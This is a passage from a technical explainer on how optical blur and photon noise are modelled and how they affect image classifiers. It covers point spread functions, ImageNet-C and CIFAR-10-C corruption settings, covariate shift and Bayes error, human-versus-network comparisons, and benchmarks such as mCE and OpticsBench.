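The Gaussian is therefore a good approximation for a two-dimensional image of a thin specimen, but a poor one for a thick specimen. *Light Microscopy at Maximal Precision* (2017) reports that the PSF of a confocal microscope broadened significantly with depth, and that assuming a constant PSF biased the measured positions and sizes of particles. When the faint outer parts of the spot matter, a sum of several Gaussians can fit them better than a single Gaussian can. *Modelling point spread function in fluorescence microscopy with a sparse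 Gaussian mixture* (Samuylov, Purwar and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach, which improves accuracy but requires more computation.

In astronomy, the blur caused by turbulent air is called seeing. Turbulence theory predicts an MTF of the form $e^{-(bf)^{5/3}}$, where $b$ sets the strength of the blur. A Gaussian would have an exponent of 2 instead of 5/3. *The effects of seeing on Sersic profiles* quotes a comparison by Saglia and colleagues (1993) in which the Gaussian's FWHM was only 4.67 percent larger than that of the turbulence PSF. But the lower exponent gives the turbulence PSF broad, faint wings, and imperfect telescope optics make them broader still.

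Trujillo and colleagues describe these wings with the Moffat function,

$$\text{brightness} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{(1 + r^2/\alpha^2)^{\beta}},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre, α sets the width, and a smaller β means stronger wings. As β increases, the function approaches a Gaussian. They find that β = 4.765 fits the turbulence theory best and that real images usually call for lower values, between 2.5 and 4. For a Gaussian, 6 percent of the light falls farther from the centre than one FWHM. For Moffat functions with the same FWHM, the share is 16 percent at β = 4.765 and 29 percent at β = 2.5. A Gaussian with the right FWHM thus reproduces the core of a star's image while leaving out much of the haze around it. According to Trujillo and colleagues, that haze can change the measured brightness profile of a galaxy by 10 to 30 percent.

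### Defocus, aberrations and blur that varies

Poor focus produces a different shape. When the sensor is too near the lens or too far from it, the cone of light from each point meets the sensor as a disc of roughly even brightness. The edge of this disc is sharp, whereas a Gaussian fades gradually. For a disc of radius $R$ pixels, the fraction of contrast that survives is

$$\frac{2\,J_1(2\pi R f)}{2\pi R f},$$

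where $J_1$ is a Bessel function, a wave that oscillates around zero and slowly dies away. The contrast reaches zero at $f$ = 0.61/R and then becomes negative, which means that bright and dark stripes change places. With $R$ = 10, stripes 16 pixels apart vanish, and stripes 12 pixels apart reappear with 13 percent of their contrast and the colours swapped. A Gaussian with the same standard deviation as this disc, σ = 5, leaves the 12-pixel stripes with 3 percent of their contrast and in the right places. Defocus can therefore add false detail to a picture, which a Gaussian blur never does.

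Lens faults distort the PSF in other ways. Coma gives each point a tail like a comet's, and astigmatism focuses horizontal and vertical lines at different distances, so that points become elongated. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, calculate such shapes from the light wave itself. An ideal lens would make the wave from a point converge on a single focus. A real lens delays some parts of the wave by $W$ wavelengths, and the PSF is then proportional to

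$$\left|\,\mathcal{F}\{A\,e^{-2\pi i W}\}\right|^2,$$

where $A$ is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside it, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies. Müller and colleagues build $W$ from a standard set of shapes called Zernike polynomials, one of which produces defocus and others coma or astigmatism. Their benchmark, OpticsBench, applies the resulting kernels to ImageNet pictures.

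The delay depends on the wavelength, so a lens may focus green light well and red light badly. Edges in the picture then have coloured fringes. The usual Gaussian blur cannot produce these fringes, because it applies the same kernel to all three colour channels.

The PSF also tends to vary between the centre of an image and its edges, which a single convolution cannot describe. Müller and colleagues nevertheless use one PSF per image, arguing that a picture of 224 × 224 pixels can represent a small region cut from a larger one. Blur also depends on distance, so a lens focused on a nearby face blurs the trees behind it. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) criticizes benchmarks that apply the same motion blur to a whole image regardless of how far away each object is, and uses depth information to make the corruptions more realistic. This objection applies less to defocus in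 outdoor scenes. Müller and colleagues point out that defocus blur hardly changes with depth beyond a certain distance, which is several metres for a typical car camera.

### Blur widths in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C contains both defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Of the two, only defocus blur counts towards the main score, which averages a model's errors over 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply Gaussian blur as one of four extra corruptions, so that researchers can tune a method without using the 15 that determine its score. TensorFlow distributes images with all 19 corruptions at 224 × 224 pixels.

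The table lists the settings in the YAMLE copy of the code. The fourth column gives the defocus disc's standard deviation along one axis (half its radius) for comparison with the Gaussian.

| Severity | Gaussian σ, large images | Defocus radius, large images | Half the radius | Gaussian σ, CIFAR-10-C | Defocus radius, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
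| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |

On large images, defocus and Gaussian blur have equal standard deviations at severities 2 to 4. They were also similarly difficult for AlexNet, the benchmark's reference network from 2012. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet's error rate was 82.0 percent under defocus blur and 78.7 percent under Gaussian blur, compared with 43.5 percent on clean images.

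On the small images of CIFAR-10-C, all of the blur at the three mildest defocus settings comes from the Gaussian used to smooth the edge of the defocus disc. The program builds the disc from the pixels whose centres lie within its radius, and at these settings the radius is 0.5 pixels or less, so the disc contains only the central pixel. The Gaussian's width is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 pixels at severities 1, 2 and 3. At severity 1, the defocus blur is practically the same operation as the benchmark's Gaussian blur.

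The MTF formula also becomes unreliable at such small widths. It describes a continuous Gaussian, but the program samples the curve at whole pixels and rescales the weights to add up to 1. At σ = 1, the sampled kernel leaves the finest stripes with 1.4 percent of their contrast, close to the formula's 0.7 percent. At σ = 0.4, the formula gives 45 percent, but the sampled kernel leaves 84 percent because 92 percent of the weight along each axis stays on the central pixel. The mildest blur in CIFAR-10-C is therefore much weaker than a continuous Gaussian blur with the same σ.

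The benchmark's blur, like its shot noise, treats stored brightness values as amounts of light. When a real lens blends a white area and a black area in equal parts, the blend has half the light of white, which a standard image file stores as 0.74 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The benchmark averages the stored values and gets 0.5. Bright areas therefore spread more visibly into dark ones in real blur than in the benchmark's, as with out-of-focus street lamps at night.

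### Blur width and image size

A blur width in pixels means little without the size of the image. The strongest Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C has a σ of 6 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, or 2.7 percent of the width. The strongest in CIFAR-10-C has a σ of 1 pixel in a picture 32 pixels wide, or 3.1 percent. Pandya and colleagues blurred 32-pixel pictures of handwritten digits with σ = 2, or 6.3 percent. The same proportion in a 224-pixel picture would require σ = 14, more than twice ImageNet-C's maximum.

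The MTF gives the same ranking. Contrast falls to half for patterns with about 7 cycles across the picture at the strongest ImageNet-C setting, 6 at the strongest CIFAR-10-C setting, and 3 for the blurred digits. The two loops of an 8 make roughly two cycles from top to bottom if the digit fills the frame, so the digit blur halves the contrast of detail only slightly finer than the loops that define the 8. The effect on a classifier also depends on how much of the frame the object fills.

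The same arithmetic applies when software resizes a photograph. Shrinking a picture from 4,000 pixels across to 224 divides the blur width by about 18, so a σ of 9 pixels in the original becomes 0.5. A σ of 6 pixels after shrinking would require a σ of about 107 pixels in the original, enough blur that most people would delete the photograph. Müller and colleagues likewise consider the more severe defocus settings an upper limit for whole images, larger than the blur that real cameras produce.

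Small objects are an exception. Suppose a distant pedestrian occupies a region 50 pixels wide, and the lens blur there has a σ of 2 pixels. Cropping that region and enlarging it to 224 pixels raises σ to about 9 pixels. Lens blur that is harmless in the whole picture can therefore exceed the strongest blur setting in ImageNet-C when a distant object is enlarged.

### Blur first, photon counting second

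In a camera, the optics spread the light before the sensor counts it. A simulation of both degradations should therefore blur the clean image first and draw the photons from the result:

$$x''(u,v) = \frac{1}{c}\,\text{Poisson}\big(c\,x'(u,v)\big), \qquad x' = G * x.$$

Here the asterisk stands for convolution, $c$ is again the expected photon count of a white pixel, and $x$ measures linear light.

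The formula also follows from treating the PSF as the probability distribution of where a single photon lands. When a Poisson stream of photons is spread over the pixels this way, each pixel receives an independent Poisson stream, so the noise stays independent from pixel to pixel however broad the blur.

Blur and shot noise together do more damage to fine detail than either does alone. At σ = 1, stripes with a period of four pixels keep 29 percent of their contrast, but the shot noise at that frequency stays just as strong because blur does not change the total number of photons. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio for those stripes would take about 12 times as many photons (1/0.29²). For the same reason, sharpening a dim photograph also amplifies its noise.

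Reversing the order produces a different image, because the blur then averages the noise as well. If the noise is independent in each pixel with standard deviation $s$, a weighted average of many pixels has the variance

$$s^2 \sum_{a,b} G(a,b)^2 \approx \frac{s^2}{4\pi\sigma^2},$$

so its standard deviation is about 0.28$s$/σ. At σ = 1, the noise falls to about 28 percent of its original strength. An evenly lit area that averages 100 photons per pixel should have a standard deviation of 10, but the reversed simulation gives 2.8. A real sensor would need almost 1,260 photons per pixel to achieve the same relative error.

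The remaining noise also changes from fine grain to soft blotches, because neighbouring pixels are now averages of mostly the same values. At σ = 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.78. Real photographs contain such noise when a camera's software smooths the picture after the exposure, so the reversed order can represent processing, though not optics.

ImageNet-C's standard tests apply one corruption at a time, so the order of noise and blur matters only when someone combines the benchmark's functions, for example to imitate a dim, blurry photograph. ImageNet-C's severity 5 shot noise has a standard deviation of 0.41 at mid-grey before clipping. Applying the severity 5 Gaussian blur after the noise reduces that standard deviation to less than 0.02, which is weaker than the mildest shot noise in CIFAR-10-C.

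## What stays the same when labels do not change

When a program adds noise to a photograph of a cat, the file keeps the label "cat", but the probability of that label given the pixel values can change. In a pure covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but this probability does not. Unchanged labels therefore don't show that a corruption is a pure covariate shift, although Schneider and colleagues and Pandya and colleagues both treat noise and blur as covariate shifts.

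### The label probability of a degraded image

As before, $p_s$ describes the clean images and $q(x' \mid x)$ the corruption. Dividing the joint probability of a degraded image and a label by the total probability of that image gives

$$p_t(y \mid x') = \int p_s(y \mid x)\, r(x \mid x')\, dx, \qquad r(x \mid x') = \frac{q(x' \mid x)\, p_s(x)}{\int q(x' \mid \tilde{x})\, p_s(\tilde{x})\, d\tilde{x}}.$$

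By Bayes' rule, $r(x \mid x')$ is the probability that $x$ was the original image, given the degraded image $x'$. The label probability of a degraded image is therefore the average of the label probabilities of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by $r(x \mid x')$. If every possible original shows a cat, the probability of "cat" is still 1, but if some show cats and others show dogs, it is between 0 and 1.

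Covariate shift requires this average to equal $p_s(y \mid x')$, the label probability of a clean image with the same pixel values as $x'$. The formula does not guarantee this. Suppose that half of a collection shows the one-pixel stripes from the earlier blurring example, and the other half shows a plain surface of brightness 150. In the clean collection, an even grey image is always "plain". The same blur turns the stripes into an identical even grey, so in the blurred collection a grey image is "plain" with probability ½. If striped images were three times as common as plain ones, blurring would change the best answer for a grey image from "plain" to "striped".

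No sharp, well-lit photograph has the pixel values of a very noisy one, so $p_s(y \mid x')$ is undefined for the noisy image and the condition for covariate shift cannot be checked there. Treating noise and blur as covariate shifts is therefore a good approximation only when the degradation is mild enough that nearly all the clean images that could plausibly have produced a degraded one share a label.

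### Why a corruption cannot add label information

The mutual information $I(y; x)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $x$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$. A corruption works from the image alone, so for someone who already has $x$, the degraded version says nothing more about the label, and $I(y; x' \mid x) = 0$. The information in both images together splits up in two ways:

$$I(y; x, x') = I(y; x) + I(y; x' \mid x) = I(y; x') + I(y; x \mid x').$$

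The second term of the first sum is zero, and the last term cannot be negative. It follows that

$$I(y; x') \le I(y; x),$$

which is the data processing inequality. It applies equally to software that later removes the noise or sharpens the image. Such software cannot add information about the label, but it may put the remaining information into a form that a clean-trained classifier handles better.

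The two sides are equal when someone could reverse the corruption exactly. A Gaussian blur reduces the contrast of every stripe pattern but never to zero, so exact arithmetic could in principle undo it, but in practice rounding and noise prevent this. At σ = 2 pixels, the finest stripes keep about three billionths of their contrast, which is lost to rounding in an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels. Much of the permanent loss from Gaussian blur therefore happens after the blur itself, when the sensor counts photons or the software rounds the brightness values.

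### Two classes, a few photons

A one-pixel sensor can show how much of an error is avoidable. Suppose a dim object gives an average of 2 photons per exposure, a bright object gives an average of 6, and both are equally common. In clean data, without shot noise, the reading is always exactly 2 or 6. With shot noise, the counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 or 6.

| Photon count | Frequency for dim objects | Frequency for bright objects | Probability that the object is dim |
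|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 4.5% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 8.9% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 13.4% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 16.1% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 1.2% | 16.1% | 0.07 |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 39.4% | 0.01 |

On clean data, any threshold between 2 and 6 separates the classes perfectly, so accuracy on that data gives no basis for choosing among them. Suppose training produces a threshold of 5.5. Under shot noise, 44.6 percent of bright objects give 5 photons or fewer, and 1.7 percent of dim objects give 6 or more, for an average error of 23.1 percent. The average error would be 16.9 percent with a threshold of 4.5 and 19.3 percent with a threshold of 2.5.

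The best threshold is 3.5, because the dim class is more likely for counts up to 3 and the bright class for counts from 4 upward. It errs 14.7 percent of the time. This is the Bayes error, the lowest rate that any classifier could reach on these counts. The error of the clean-trained classifier therefore splits into two parts:

$$23.1\% = 14.7\% \text{ (unavoidable)} + 8.4\% \text{ (avoidable)}.$$

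All of the avoidable error comes from counts of 4 and 5, which never occurred in the clean data. At a count of 2, the clean-trained classifier still gives the best answer, "dim", but its confidence should be lower, because the probability that the object is dim falls from 1 in the clean data to 0.86 in the noisy data. The noise reduces the information about the label from 1 bit to about 0.51 bits.

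More light can almost eliminate the unavoidable error without reducing the avoidable error. With ten times as many photons, the classes average 20 and 60, and the Bayes error falls to about 0.05 percent. A classifier with its threshold at 55 would still be perfect on clean data but would err about 12 percent of the time under shot noise, and almost all of that error is avoidable.

### Importance weighting

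Under a true covariate shift, there is a way to correct the training without any labels from the target. The method, importance weighting, goes back to work that Shimodaira published in 2000. It gives each training example a weight equal to how much more common such an input is in use than in training:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)},$$

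where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The equation holds because the label probabilities cancel when they are the same in source and target.

*A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) gives the example of a medical test that researchers develop on volunteers and then use on the general public. If a tenth of the volunteers but a fifth of the public are over 70, each older volunteer gets a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.89. The training then reflects the public's ages, as long as the disease looks the same in volunteers and the public.

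The method fails for the photon counts because weighting changes only how much each training example influences the result and cannot supply examples with missing counts, such as 4. The clean data contain only counts of 2 and 6, which make up just 24 percent of the noisy counts. The formula gives weights of about 0.32 to the clean readings of 2 and 0.17 to those of 6, but every threshold between 2 and 6 still has a weighted error of zero.

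The source and target distributions overlap even less for real images, because they have so many pixels. Suppose evenly lit walls of known brightness are photographed at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, with independent Gaussian noise in each of the 150,528 values. If the noise is only 10 percent stronger in the target images than in the source images, the logarithm of the weight averages −0.0085 per value for a source image. The total over the whole image is about −1,284, so a typical weight is about $10^{-558}$. The weights still average 1 in theory, but only because of source images so rare that no real collection would contain one.

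Scott cites a 2012 argument by Ben-David and Urner that covariate shift alone does not guarantee good performance on the target, even when the source and target cover the same inputs and no input is vastly more common in one than in the other.

Scott studies a weaker assumption, in which label probabilities may change as long as their order stays the same. If one input is more likely than another to be positive in the source, it is also more likely to be positive in the target. The aim is to find as many positives as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of the target inputs. Scott shows that labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough for this if the source covers every input that occurs in the target.

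The photon counts do not meet that last condition, but the same idea works if we assume that a higher count always makes a bright object more likely. About half of the objects are bright, so the classifier should flag the highest half of the counts. Counts of 4 or more make up 49.6 percent of the total, which gives the best threshold, 3.5. Photographs have no such obvious order, so adapting to them requires other assumptions.

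### People as a measure of avoidable error

Nobody can calculate the Bayes error for photographs, because that would require the full distribution of possible images. But the error rate of people, or of networks retrained on photon counts, sets an upper limit on the Bayes error for the degraded images they classify. If people get 60 percent of a set of noisy images right, the best possible classifier would do at least as well, so the Bayes error is at most 40 percent, apart from sampling error.

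Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used people to test whether networks misclassify degraded images because the information needed to classify them is gone. They recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Participants first viewed 25 clean examples of each breed and could look at them again during the test. They averaged 92.9 percent accuracy on clean images. The researchers discarded the data of one person who scored 8 percent.

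The test images had Gaussian blur with σ from 2 to 10 pixels, or Gaussian noise with s from 40 to 200 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. People classified both kinds more accurately than VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 did, even after the researchers had trained the networks further on the same type of distortion. Human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster under noise. Under strong distortion, the networks trained on clean images assigned most images to one or two breeds.

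The scoring may exaggerate the human advantage at the milder levels. Each participant saw the most distorted version of an image first. A correct answer counted for all the milder versions, and a wrong one led to another try at the next milder level. The networks followed the same procedure. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would score 41 percent at the mildest distortion, after five tries, while a network that always named the same breed would score 10 percent no matter how many tries it had. The comparison is fairest at the strongest distortion, where everyone has had only one try.

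In a second study, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam tested eight people in a laboratory on easier categories, such as elephants and flamingos. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move. Their accuracy on clean images was 99.3 percent. Networks trained on distorted images came close to human accuracy at most distortion levels but fell behind at the strongest ones. The human advantage at those levels cannot come from extra guesses or from studying the image at length.

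*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on twelve kinds of image degradation, using about 83,000 human trials. One kind was uniform noise, which adds a random number to each pixel, with every value in a range equally likely. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that at one level of this noise, people still chose the right one of 16 categories 50 to 60 percent of the time, while all the networks were essentially at chance, 6.25 percent. At least about 44 percentage points of the networks' error at that level was therefore avoidable.

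Geirhos found that networks trained on a distortion were consistently more accurate than people on images with that distortion. This seems to contradict Dodge and Karam, whose retrained networks were still less accurate than people. Small training sets may explain the difference, since Dodge and Karam used only 250 training photographs in their first study and 200 in their second.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models, including vision transformers and networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of altered images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern that limited further visual processing, so people might have done better with more time.

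Averaged over all 17 sets, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 55.9 percent accuracy. Noisy Student, a network trained with 300 million images, reached 82.9 percent, well above the human average. The best models beat people on uniform noise, but people remained ahead on low-pass filtering, a form of blur. So even the best networks of 2021 still made avoidable errors under blur, although only four people took that test, with 1,280 trials each.

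Newer models have probably narrowed the gap with people. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, DINOv2's accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points under defocus blur. But those tests used the 1,000 ImageNet categories rather than 16, so they do not show whether DINOv2 has caught up with people.

### When the object is no longer visible

A degraded image keeps its label even when nobody can see the object any more. Geirhos and colleagues therefore left conditions out of their benchmark scores when people averaged below 20 percent accuracy, which removed the two strongest levels of both noise and blur. They reasoned that comparisons with human errors are pointless when people are guessing. The rule also excludes any cases in which a network can still use information that people cannot.

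Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) left severity 5 of ImageNet-C out of *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for editing the internal representations of vision models. They judged that such strong degradation often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. CLIP lost the most accuracy at that level, and if they are right, some of that loss was unavoidable. They illustrate their decision with sample images but do not report how well people classify them.

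For shot noise, the earlier human tests give some reason to doubt that judgement. At severity 5, the noise at mid-grey has a standard deviation of 0.41 before clipping, or about 105 on the scale from 0 to 255. In their study of dog breeds, Dodge and Karam extended the noise range to 200 because people in preliminary tests were still highly accurate at 100. The comparison is loose because those tests used Gaussian noise and only ten categories, but it suggests that people could still recognise many of the objects at severity 5. Images at that level make up a fifth of the test images for each corruption in standard ImageNet-C scores. Testing people on them would show how much of the networks' error on those images is avoidable.

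## Benchmarks and the accuracy losses they show

Most published figures on noise and blur come from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet by applying 15 corruptions to every photograph at five severities, which makes 3.75 million test images in all. The 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (scattered pixels with wildly wrong values)
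- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy images also have slight compression damage. For example, shot noise at severity 5 should leave only four brightness levels per colour, but compression spreads the pixel values slightly around those levels. A researcher who downloads the files therefore tests on somewhat different images from one who runs the corruption code and passes the result straight to a network.

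A network tested on ImageNet-C may train on ImageNet's training photographs and any other collection, but not on ImageNet-C's images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the 15 corruptions, and they ask anyone who does to say so clearly. A small experiment in *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) shows how such training can affect scores. A digit classifier got 93.7 percent of motion-blurred digits right. Further training on motion blur raised this to 99.3 percent, while further training on 30 other corruptions raised it only to 94.7 percent. The 99.3 percent score measures how well a network learns one known blur, and the 94.7 percent score is closer to how well it handles an unexpected one.

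However, the rule allows training on other distortions, some of which closely resemble the test corruptions. For example, speckle noise, one of the benchmark's four extra corruptions, multiplies each pixel by a random factor near 1 and looks much like shot noise.

### Corruption error, with a worked example

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E_{j,c}$ is the share of images that the network misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $j$, its corruption error (CE) is

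$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} E_{j,c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{j,c}},$$

usually written as a percentage. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network that does well on clean images will usually do well on corrupted ones too, even if it loses just as much accuracy. The relative corruption error isolates the loss by first subtracting the error on clean images:

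$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \left(E_{j,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{j,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

Defocus blur, for example, raises AlexNet's error from 43.5 percent on clean images to an average of 82.0 percent over the five severities. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9 percent and a defocus corruption error of 75, so its average error under defocus is 0.75 × 82.0 = 61.5 percent. Its error rises by 37.6 points, compared with 38.5 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is 37.6/38.5, or 98 percent.

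ResNet-50 thus classifies many more blurred images correctly than AlexNet, but its advantage on clean images is almost as large. VGG-19, which came out between the two, has a corruption error of 89 but a relative corruption error of 118, because blur lowers its accuracy by 45 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw the same pattern across all 15 corruptions and concluded that relative robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

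The relative measure can also mislead, because a network that is poor on clean images has less accuracy to lose. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images. Its clean error was 46.2 percent and its corruption error for defocus was 97, which corresponds to an average error of about 80 percent. The rise is only 33 points, for a relative score of about 87. By that score it looks more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50, though it gets about four out of five defocused images wrong and the ordinary network about three out of five. Any relative score should therefore be reported with the clean accuracy.

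Both measures also average over severities. A corruption error of 75 could come from a network that stays accurate under mild blur but fails under strong blur, or from one whose accuracy declines steadily. For a camera whose blur width is known, the error at the nearest severity is more useful than the average.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a network's predictions are. Each sequence has more than 30 frames and starts from one validation photograph. In the noise sequences, each later frame is the original with a different sample of faint noise added, and the score is based on how often the network's prediction differs from its prediction for the original. The score doesn't use the correct label, so a network that is consistently wrong can still score well.

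### Noise and blur behind a single average

Three of the 15 corruptions are noise and four are blur, so together they make up almost half of the mCE, but it is still hard to tell from the mCE how well a model handles either one. For example, *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports nearly the same mCE for two altered versions of ResNet-50. One was trained on images with speckle noise, and the other has squeeze-and-excitation layers, which strengthen or weaken whole groups of activations depending on the content of the image.

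| Network | mCE | Shot noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 82 | 75 | 78 |
| Trained with speckle noise | 68.3 | 47 | 70 | 77 |
| With squeeze-and-excitation layers | 68.2 | 66 | 71 | 67 |

Speckle training lowered the mCE by 8.4 points, and the three noise corruptions account for 6.1 of those points. The speckle-trained network is clearly the better choice for a sharp camera in dim light. It is hardly better than the original for a camera on a shaking vehicle, but the mCE does not show this.

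The average also counts similar corruptions several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured the similarity by asking how far training on one corruption helps with another. They trained three copies of a network: one on clean images, one with corruption 1 added to half of the images, and one with corruption 2 added to half. For each copy they calculated $R$, its accuracy under a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap between the two corruptions is

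$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)} - R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)} - R_2^{(0)}} + \frac{R_1^{(2)} - R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)} - R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\},$$

where the lower number gives the test corruption and the upper one the training corruption, with 0 for clean training.

As an invented example, suppose a classifier trained on clean images keeps 30 percent of its accuracy under noise and 40 percent under blur. A copy trained with noise keeps 80 and 45 percent, and a copy trained with blur keeps 40 and 80 percent. On blurred images, noise training therefore gives 5/40 of the gain from blur training, and on noisy images, blur training gives 10/50 of the gain from noise training. The overlap score is the average of these two fractions, about 0.16, compared with 1 for identical corruptions.

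Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 of ImageNet's categories. Two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, so a network that is robust to one will usually be robust to the others. Corruptions that damage texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped significantly as a group. But noise and blur are far from interchangeable, since speckle training in the table above cut the corruption error by 35 points for shot noise and by only 5 for defocus blur.

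This repetition favours methods that target texture damage. Laugros and colleagues put the noises, blurs and pixelation in one group and the other seven corruptions in a second. One training method, which adds noise designed to be as harmful as possible, lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's average corruption error by 21 points in the first group and 5 in the second. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of simple image edits such as shifts and reduced colour depth, lowered it by 15 and 8 points.

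They also found that two corruptions, a uniform border around the picture and a uniform square covering part of it, did not overlap with any of the benchmark's 15. Three of the four robust networks they tested did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both. A low mCE is therefore weak evidence that a network will handle kinds of corruption the benchmark leaves out.

### CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C

CIFAR-10-C, which contains 32×32-pixel images in ten categories, has much milder noise than ImageNet-C but comparable blur relative to image size. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020), a classifier trained on clean CIFAR images reached only 31 percent accuracy under Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel, the width of the strongest Gaussian blur in CIFAR-10-C. The paper reports this as a 55 percent decrease, which implies a clean accuracy of 86 percent if the decrease is in percentage points,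 or 69 percent if it is relative. The first is more plausible for a network of that time.

MNIST-C is a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions, set each to a single strength that caused a network to make errors but left the digits readable, and kept 15 that caused different kinds of failure. They kept shot noise, frosted-glass blur and motion blur but dropped Gaussian and defocus blur, so MNIST-C doesn't directly test the blur of a Gaussian PSF.

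Their basic network had 99.2 percent accuracy on clean MNIST digits, 98.3 percent with shot noise, 94.0 percent with glass blur and 93.7 percent with motion blur. Errors roughly doubled under shot noise and rose about eightfold under the two blurs. Shot noise may have had a smaller effect partly because MNIST digits are white strokes on black, and shot noise leaves black pixels black, so most of the picture stays clean.

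Three adversarially trained networks averaged 79 to 81 percent accuracy over the 15 corruptions, against 91 percent for the basic network. However, all four were within 0.4 points of one another on shot noise and within 1.3 points on each of the two blurs. The adversarially trained networks fell behind mainly on other corruptions, such as brightness, where one of them scored 10 percent, so here too the average is a poor guide to accuracy under photon noise or blur.

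### Lens faults in OpticsBench

ImageNet-C's defocus blur is a disc with the same shape in every colour. OpticsBench, which Müller and colleagues built on the same 50,000 photographs, replaces it with the blur patterns that real lens faults produce. It groups eight Zernike shapes in pairs to make four corruptions: astigmatism, coma, trefoil (a three-cornered spot), and defocus combined with spherical aberration, in which the edge and centre of the lens focus at different distances. Each corruption uses one of its two shapes, chosen at random for each image. Applying all four corruptions to every photograph at five severities gives a million test images.

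A comparison of blur shapes is fair only if the blurs are equally strong. Müller and colleagues matched each shape to the disc-shaped blur of the same severity in ImageNet-C, adjusting the strength of the lens fault in steps of 0.1 wavelengths. One criterion was the spatial frequency at which contrast falls to half, measured along four directions across the blur spot. Others compared blurred versions of a test chart of randomly placed discs. No single adjustment can satisfy all of these criteria, because faults such as astigmatism blur some directions more than others. They therefore chose the best overall match, so part of any difference in accuracy could come from a remaining difference in strength.

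The tests covered 70 networks, including ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers. Under astigmatism at severity 5, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by almost 65 percentage points. If its clean accuracy was 76 percent, as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, it dropped to about 11 percent. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through deliberately damaged networks, lost 52 points. These losses are extreme cases, since real cameras rarely blur a whole picture so strongly.

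The ranking of the networks also changed with the shape of the blur. Müller and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four networks form six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Müller and colleagues conclude that disc-shaped blur is only a weak proxy for real lens faults and that each type of blur needs its own test. They also turned their blur patterns into a training method, OpticsAugment.

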